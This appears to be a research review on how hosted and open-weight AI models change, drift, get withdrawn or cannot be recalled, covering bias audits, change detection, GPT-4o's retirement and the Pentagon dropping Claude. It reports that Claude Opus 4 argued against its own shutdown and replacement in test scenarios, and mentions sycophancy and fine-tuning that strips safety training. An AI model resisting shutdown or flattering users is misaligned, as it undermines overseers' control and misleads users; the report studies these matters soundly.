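One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so we don't know how often two raters would have agreed. This uncertainty affects the averages more than the zeros, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples to each zero. The scores also measure only what a company publishes, so a provider that never changed its models but published nothing about them would score badly.

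Providers could disclose changes better. The host Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check later whether the version has changed. This works less well when the weights are secret, because outsiders cannot compute the hash themselves and would have to trust the one the provider reports. Abraham and Bucknall also propose requiring providers to run a new safety evaluation after a large change in capability, update the documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and add an entry to a public log after any change to a component such as the system prompt.

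### One bias, measured over 13 months

Facchini's audit is the best evidence so far on what happens to a test result as a hosted model ages. Facchini had models from five providers act as venture investors. Each request contained a start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

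In all 16 runs, the models gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to those from three less prestigious universities. Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. By then, the average extra funding it gave founders from the elite universities had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and it no longer gave founders with French names more than those with white American names.

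Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls. So GPT-4.1's overall pattern probably changed, but the fall in the elite bonus could be chance. Ordinary variation is a less likely explanation because the prompts were identical in both years and a repeat five weeks after the second test gave nearly the same elite bonus, though there was only one repeat. The 2025 records don't name the model that answered, so Facchini had to rely on the saved code to show which model the test had requested.

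The newer models kept the bias in different forms. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others. Its successor cut this gap to about €9,000, but the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit that looked only at funded founders would have reported an improvement.

This complicates rules that make an audit valid for a fixed time. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. All the notice periods in the table above are shorter than that.

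### Detecting a change from outside

An early, much-cited comparison shows how easily such measurements can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of its code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). Part of this fall occurred because the June version often put formatting marks around its code, so a test that ran the whole answer failed even when the code was correct. This was still a problem for any deployer whose software ran the whole answer, but the result does not show that GPT-4 had become that much worse at programming.

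Chishti and colleagues cite the fall as a change without a new version, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were explicitly different. The comparison is therefore better evidence that updates can break things than that providers update models silently.

To detect a silent update, an outsider has to distinguish it from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. Some of this variation comes from the random choice of tokens, and some from other users' requests, which slightly alter the calculations. Outsiders usually collect many answers at two different times and test whether they differ more than chance would explain. This can take a lot of text. One project ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day at a cost of $5 a day, and its creator stopped after 40 days.

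Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method for APIs that reveal token probabilities. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this, say, ten times on each date and average the result for each token. The test score is the average gap between the two dates:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i on the two dates. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 in May and −0.55, −1.10 and −2.55 in June. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so S, their average, is 0.10. To test whether that is unusual, a program randomly splits all 20 samples into two groups 1,000 times and calculates S each time. If only three splits give 0.10 or more, the probability of getting an S that large by chance is about 0.3%, and the model has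 probably changed.

The researchers tested this method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. The table compares it with two methods that use only the text of the answers. The accuracy figure is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are calculated for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
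| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Share of 100 algebra questions answered correctly | 0.88 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of longer answers | 0.67 | $146 |

The small difference in accuracy between the first two methods could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is very large. The main drawback is that most APIs don't reveal these probabilities. Only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, did. The method also doesn't show what has changed or whether the change matters.

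Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get round the first problem with prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. They turn random sampling down as far as possible, which normally makes the model give the same token every time, but with these prompts it keeps switching between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and then one of the tokens stops appearing.

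An observer can find prompts on which a model is nearly tied between two tokens by sending thousands of random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. A single prompt is not enough to detect a change, because an unchanged model that is perfectly tied has a one in four chance of giving the same token three times in a row. The chance of this happening on all of five independent prompts is about one in 1,000. In a test on nine small models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

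Both teams also tried their methods on commercial services:

- Using token probabilities, the first team monitored 189 model endpoints (a model as served by one particular company) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models. There were none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.
- Using tied prompts, the second team monitored 53 fairly cheap endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's own changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

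We don't know how many of the others were false alarms, because providers rarely confirm a change. When the first team asked four companies, two did not reply and two declined to give details. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint. The first team therefore counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above normal, so it must have missed some smaller changes.

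Providers can also make outside testing harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require answers of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover benchmarking. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, explicitly bans it.

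### Blocking a new version until it passes

Deployers usually care less about whether a model has changed than about whether their own product still works. OpenAI advises customers to run their own regression tests before they switch. Chishti and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the deployer writes down what the model must do, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocks any version that fails in even one group, however good its average. For a programming assistant, the rules might be that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, every structured data file is valid, and no code breaks a security rule.

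The researchers tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Login code and database queries stayed stable between versions, but structured data often broke. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra information that the deployer's software would not have been built to handle. One database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent update. This evidence is weak because they used Claude's website, where they could not fix the exact version or turn off random sampling, and ran each prompt only three to five times.

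Random variation is a problem for any such test. Suppose a deployer requires 95 correct answers out of 100. A good version that is right 96% of the time would fail about 21% of the time, and a worse one that is right 92% of the time would pass about 18% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same 95% threshold, the good version would fail only about 5% of the time and the worse one would almost never pass. A small company may not have 1,000 good test questions, or people to write them.

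A deployer can block a new version only if the provider offers it under a new name. If the provider changes the serving software behind the old name, the deployer can detect the change only afterwards, and then adjust its prompts or switch models. A sensible routine would be to run a cheap detector every hour and the full set of tests whenever it signals a change. If no new version has passed the tests by the time the provider retires the old one, the deployer has to accept a version that failed, find another provider or do without.

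### The cost of standing still

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why fixed versions are useful. A deployer using the August 2024 snapshot would not have received the new weights, so it would have avoided the extra flattery without having to notice it. It could also have kept using that snapshot long afterwards, since OpenAI does not plan to shut it down until January 2027.

But a deployer who stays on the snapshot also keeps the faults in its weights for almost two and a half years. If OpenAI had corrected dangerous advice about ibuprofen in a later version, the deployer's customers would still be getting the old answer. GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities a year after Facchini first measured this preference.

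The comparison with an unpatched website is a little unfair, however, because the provider still runs the servers. It can put a new safety filter around old weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or shut down a dangerous snapshot. A newer version is also not always better. Every successor that Facchini tested had the same bias, and DeepSeek's gave elite founders an average advantage of about €75,000, more than double the earlier version's figure of about €31,000.

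## Why published weights cannot be recalled

A provider can add a filter to an old snapshot of a hosted model or shut it down, but a developer that publishes weights can do neither to the copies people download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI could return users to the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models.

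### From publication to products

Suppose a developer publishes a model and learns a month later that it gives the dangerous advice about ibuprofen. Deleting the download page would stop people from getting the model there. But a copy already on someone's computer runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off.

The developer could change the licence, but new terms normally apply only to copies people obtain afterwards. Many licences also give a developer little to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive open-source licences. The most common is Apache 2.0, whose copyright permission is irrevocable and which, the paper argues, leaves no room for limits on how people use a model. Some developers write licences that forbid harmful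 uses, but an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that these had not been rigorously tested in court and could create a "false sense of security".

Other people soon make compressed copies of published weights, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits. If the developer corrects the original, each compressed copy keeps the fault until somebody makes a new one, and the developer can replace only the files it published itself. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, lists 28,531 conversions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a popular format for compressed copies. The Qwen team had published 54 of them.

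People also fine-tune models, training them further for a particular task. Call the original weights *w* and the change made by fine-tuning *d*, so the altered model is *w* + *d*. If the developer later makes a repair *r*, it publishes *w* + *r*, but the altered model is still *w* + *d*. Its owner can repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired weights, which requires the training data, computing power and a new round of tests. Adding the repair to the altered model, to get *w* + *d* + *r*, takes less work but may fail because the developer worked out *r* for a model without *d*.

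Altered models can themselves be altered, producing families of related models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one family, people made 13 compressed copies and 5 fine-tuned versions directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, and another 128 models descended from two of those fine-tuned versions. A repair to IBM's original would help these models only if somebody passed it on at every step. Licences also changed along the way, usually becoming more permissive and sometimes departing from the original's terms.

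The Qwen family is far larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, and its report, as quoted by Constellation Research, says that 180 to 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba puts the total above 300,000. Alibaba may be including copies on other sites or counting differently. Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name their parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), so a developer that wanted to warn the owners of all these models would struggle to find them.

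Finally, a company may build one of these copies into an app. A user who gets the bad advice about ibuprofen there will probably complain to the app's maker and may never learn whose weights the app uses. The original developer can announce the fault and hope that the company notices. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also warns that when many products rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model can make those products fail together.

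### Whether corrected versions replace old ones

*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how often owners update. It compares how often open-source software projects that use downloadable models changed those models with how often they changed their libraries (packages of ready-made code). The data cover 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases.

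| | Models | Libraries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Changes that added one | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Changes that removed one | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Changes that swapped one for another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Changes that updated one to a new version | Not counted | 38.9% |

When projects changed their models, they usually added a model and kept the old ones. Developers recorded a reason for 328 of the 1,426 model changes. Of those 328, only 11 were responses to an update of a model or related software, and another 12 happened because a model or feature had been retired.

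These figures suggest that corrected models spread slowly, but they don't measure it directly. The researchers did not track who installed corrections for known faults. They also could not count cases in which a developer replaced the files under the same name, and some programs pick up the new files the next time they download the model. Many of the projects use small models for narrow tasks, where an old version may still work well.

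Download figures also show that old models stay in use for years. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, and none from 2026. One small model that helps software search text was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Hugging Face (2026) counted only 13 million users in 2025, so automated systems presumably fetched the same file repeatedly. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people would encounter a fault.

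### Removed models and the copies that remained

Developers and websites have tried to withdraw published models. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone soon posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not recover the copies people had already saved. In 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Other users uploaded the same files again under a different name.

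A larger removal followed in 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made for deepfakes. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reporting that about 5,000 of them then moved to Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images of real people made without their consent, but it depends on reports and moderation to find models that break this rule. It could delete these copies too, but not the ones on users' own machines.

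The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research summary that international experts wrote for governments, says that taking a model off the main platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Determined users can still get a copy if someone has saved it or posted it elsewhere.

Hugging Face has some influence even over people who run models on their own computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) studies llama.cpp, a program for running models this way, and argues that Hugging Face gains power by organising how people find and run these models. For example, Hugging Face can make a model harder to find or put a warning on its page.

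Developers lose most of their control over a model when they publish its weights, so some take more care beforehand. The Chinese company Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI. The company could still have changed its mind at any point before it published the weights.

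### Hosts as a partial exception

Many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts such as Together AI and Groq. A host can install corrected weights, add a filter or stop serving a model for all its customers at once. Those customers also face the same risk of a bad or unannounced change as users of any other hosted model.

The model's developer cannot make these changes itself. It can ask each host to make them, but a permissive licence gives it no way to require this. If a host complies, its customers can switch to another host or download the weights. For example, after Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026, people who had the weights could still run the model.

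Download counts do not measure how much of a model's use goes through hosts. A host may serve a million people from a single download. Automated tests may also add a thousand downloads to the count without anyone using the model. Hugging Face warns that its figures leave out use through APIs and private installations. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the popularity of open models, draws mainly on Hugging Face's data.

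The share of users who rely on the main hosts is probably highest for the most capable models, because those models are so large. The biggest open model of 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights, according to The AI Wire. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. Models with more than 100 billion weights account for 1% of all downloads on Hugging Face, while models with fewer than one billion account for 83%. A repair or a refusal by the main hosts could therefore reach most users of a very large model, but few users of a small one. It would do little to stop a government or criminal group with its own servers.

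### How long built-in safeguards last

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it. This training is part of the weights, so every copy includes it. Filters outside the model are less reliable because someone running a copy can leave them out.

Safeguards in the weights are also fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. Someone with a copy of the weights can also remove the training on purpose. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of published text models have been altered in this way, and that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make this slow and expensive, and one skilled group can still do the work and publish the result for everyone else.

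The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because an owner cannot restore knowledge that the model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. A filter described by Casper and colleagues used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

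However, filtering works better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow topics or for behaviour such as rudeness. It is also hard to apply where useful and harmful skills overlap, as in computer security. One version had little effect on gpt-oss, and outsiders can't easily work out why because developers publish few details of their filters.

Nobody can strengthen a copy of a model after release, so the developer has to consider beforehand what a skilled attacker could turn it into. To test this before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the model for harmful tasks and reported that none reached its threshold for high capability. This is more informative than testing whether the normal version refuses harmful requests, but the result may not hold, because attackers can use methods and data that did not exist when OpenAI ran the test.

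### Advantages of a copy nobody else can change

Nobody can force a bad update on someone who runs their own copy of a model. A hospital that did so would have avoided the GPT-4o update, Anthropic's routing error and xAI's prompt changes. It would make its own mistakes in prompts and serving software, but its engineers could look up what they had changed and when.

A private copy also lets researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same weights. Facchini, who tested hosted models, could retest only one of four under the same name after a year. Researchers who use downloaded weights can keep the file and publish its hash with their results so that others can check they have the same one. They would also need to keep the software and settings to get identical answers. Weights alone are not enough to repeat the original training, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, because most developers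 keep their data and training code private.

A downloaded copy keeps working if the developer closes, raises its prices or loses interest in the model, and it keeps working through political disputes. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A similar ban could have stopped new downloads of an open model, but people abroad who already had it could have kept using it. Owners can also run a model offline and without sending private data to another company.

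Some work is possible only because a provider can't interfere. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company's staff tried to study the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to The AI Wire, they finished it with a compressed copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Attackers have the same freedom, and an open model cannot distinguish someone studying the code to stop an attack from someone studying it to copy one.

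Anyone with a copy of an open model can repair it by retraining it, or pay someone else to, even when its developer won't. Researchers are trying to make such repairs easier. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch that organisations can add to a fine-tuned model without retraining it, even if they know little about how its supplier trained it. The paper concentrates on small models with one to two billion weights.

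*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting open models would move the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, and contrasts them with uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which governments can find and inspect. It therefore proposes controls on the hardware that runs AI. The comparison is reasonable for models that people have already published, and Civitai's ban did send models elsewhere. It is weaker for an unreleased model, because the developer may have the only copy.

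### Added risk as open models improve

Whether to publish a particular model depends partly on what people could do without it. Policy researchers call the difference marginal risk:

Marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it does not

If a new model gives attackers only what they can already get from search engines or older models, publishing its weights adds almost no risk, even though nobody can recall them.

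The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this approach in a July 2024 report. It concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA (2024) instead recommended that the government monitor the risks, partly because evidence was lacking. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the report's statement that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

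Monitoring was a reasonable answer for the models of 2024, but releases are permanent. If monitoring reveals that a released model is dangerous, a government may know to stop the next release, but it cannot undo that one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to another weakness: small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each of ten releases raises the yearly chance of some disaster by half a percentage point. Each increase looks minor next to the models already available, but together they raise the chance by five points. The comparison also gets more lenient over time, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

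Open models have improved greatly since NTIA wrote its report. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent tests. By late 2026 the open models included Amazon's Ergo, France's Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, and the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones. According to The AI Wire, Chinese companies released a larger open model than any American company did in almost every month of 2026.

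If the gap stays this small, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model will probably be in downloadable weights within about a year, unless developers of open models keep it out. The hosted model's provider would have that long to learn how people misuse the ability and to improve its filters. Developers of open models could apply those lessons only to weights they had not yet published.

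## Withdrawing a model that people and institutions depend on

The provider of a hosted model can stop supplying it at any time, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. Withdrawal is the last resort if nobody can repair a fault in the model, but it may be difficult once millions of people talk to the model and organisations have built their work around it. The claim that a widely used model becomes too embedded to remove can be tested against two cases: OpenAI took GPT-4o away from ChatGPT users twice, and the US Department of Defense stopped using Claude.

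### GPT-4o is removed, restored and retired

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original ChatGPT model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users began protesting within hours. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o within a day, after many requests from paying customers. Those customers could choose the model again within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

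OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February, giving users much less notice than its API customers usually get. The company said it had used the complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Three days before the shutdown, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Wu's count of protest posts peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

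By then, users had had six months to try the alternatives, and OpenAI six months to improve them. The company also faced at least a dozen lawsuits over GPT-4o, which gave it a strong reason to go through with the withdrawal. It isn't clear which of these mattered most. But OpenAI withdrew the model from the same service despite more protest than in August, so the August protest had not shown that GPT-4o was impossible to remove.

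OpenAI's main evidence that few people still depended on GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users chose it each day. That could still be many people, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was 500,000. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among paying users, because free users could not choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o, which may have driven away some of the users most attached to it.

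OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that GPT-4o would remain available through the API. However, chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias for the version used in ChatGPT, stopped working on 17 February. According to Wu, the newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024. People who knew how to use the API could therefore still talk to a version of GPT-4o, but not the one they had used in 2025.

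### What the #keep4o protesters wanted

Most of the protest took place on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and two studies have analysed the posts. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and recorded which of ten kinds of content it contained. About 27% of the posts described a relationship with the model, such as friendship or emotional support, and 13% described practical dependence, such as work built around it. The 6% that described both are counted in each figure. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business.

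Lai also tested whether being forced to switch made people angrier. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights and consent (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% mentioned rights. The sample is very small, and a program found these posts by matching phrases, so the result may partly reflect a link between two kinds of angry wording. Still, it suggests a provider could avoid some of the protest by giving people notice and a choice, even if it can do little about the grief.

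Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts into them. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards up to two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
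| --- | --- |
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights or the fairness of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%. These percentages are provisional. One person has checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts, but nobody has yet checked the coding of demands in the same way. For the six reasons in the table, that person's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

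*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction, not a rational judgement that users had lost useful abilities. Relationships were the most common reason in both studies. But in Wu's study, more than a quarter of the posts that gave a reason said that nothing else was as good, and Lai found people whose work had suffered. The comments in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) are also mixed. A Japanese user reported crying all morning, while an English-speaking user complained that the new model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. The two kinds of loss are hard to separate, since someone who writes fiction with a model may need its warmth for the work.

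Neither study measures how many users felt this way. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270, at about ten posts per account. Anyone who liked GPT-5, or quietly moved to Gemini, had little reason to post under #keep4o. Because the hashtag would attract few people who had already switched, the finding that protesters rarely discussed moving elsewhere is also weaker. Only 2% of Wu's posts were mainly about alternatives, and Lai argues that many users could not imagine their companion existing on another service.

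Some of the people who found GPT-4o hardest to give up may have been among those it was most likely to harm. OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, and an OpenAI employee wrote on X in November 2025 that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it "dies soon". If a fault makes a model more pleasant to talk to, as sycophancy does, users may object when it is removed. A provider that counts only complaints could then keep a model because of a fault that is a reason to withdraw it.

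### Replika's change of February 2023

A provider can cause a similar loss while keeping its service running. Replika is an app that offers an AI friend or partner, and roughly half of its users are in a romantic relationship with theirs. In February 2023, its maker, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play. Users' companions kept their names and appearance but now refused advances they used to accept.

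In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) treated the change as a natural experiment because Luka had imposed it on everyone, regardless of how they were feeling. They build on research showing that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by deep traits, such as personality and memory, than by surface ones. A companion that suddenly behaves differently may therefore seem to its user like a different being with the same face, which the researchers call identity discontinuity.

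On Replika's forum on Reddit, the share of posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the change, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). A fivefold rise straight after an abrupt change is good evidence that the change upset people. It does not show how many, because a few distressed users may have written many of the posts and most users probably never wrote on the forum. Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times afterwards, so users may have been reacting to more than one change.

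The Replika case matters for hosted models because providers change behaviour far more often than they retire models. OpenAI's rollback of April 2025, for example, removed a personality that some users had liked. That version had been available for only a few days, so probably few people had grown attached to it. A provider that waits a year to correct the same fault will probably meet more resistance.

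### What Anthropic keeps after retiring a model

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) partly addresses these losses. The company promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promises to interview each model before retiring it and record the answers, including any preferences about future models, though it does not promise to act on them.

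Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model, researchers need old models for comparison, and the models might have experiences that matter morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety, because Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced in fictional test scenarios. It mostly did so by ethical means, but when the scenario left no other option, it behaved in ways that worried Anthropic. A model that acts this way could obstruct its own withdrawal, although there is no sign that this happened with GPT-4o or at the Pentagon.

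Preserving weights is cheap, since even a model with a trillion of them fits on one large disk. Serving the model is expensive, because machines must keep the weights in memory even when few people use it. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. The promise to preserve weights therefore lets the company bring a model back later, but it doesn't help users who lose access in the meantime. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

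Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chatbot and to API users who ask for it. When staff interviewed the model, its answers included a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for other models.

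Continued access of this kind makes withdrawal easier to accept, but it is unsuitable for a model withdrawn because it is dangerous rather than old. If Opus 3 had a serious fault, continued access would keep exposing the people who loved it most to that fault. A provider can still preserve a faulty model's weights without letting anyone use it.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Claude became the first large language model on the US military's classified networks in late 2024, through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and the software company Palantir. Staff used it to summarise intelligence, search large datasets and write code. Palantir also built it into Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

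Claude was the only AI model approved for classified work until early 2026, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). In January, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that the military could lose access to the model during a fight. He said the department's leaders then realised how much they depended on one supplier.

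Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on limits on using Claude for surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, 2026). The Pentagon got six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

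Within about a week, ten defence companies backed by one investment firm had stopped or reduced their use of Claude for military work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The military was slower to switch. On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving its operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

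Many staff did not want to move. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to set up automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others complied but found their work harder, and one official said staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand in Excel. The report relies heavily on anonymous sources, so it is good evidence that some staff resisted but not of how many did.

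Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department was much faster. By 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September, Michael said that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

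On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. The statement came 220 days after Trump's order and more than a month after Hegseth's deadline at the end of August, and nobody has explained the delay.

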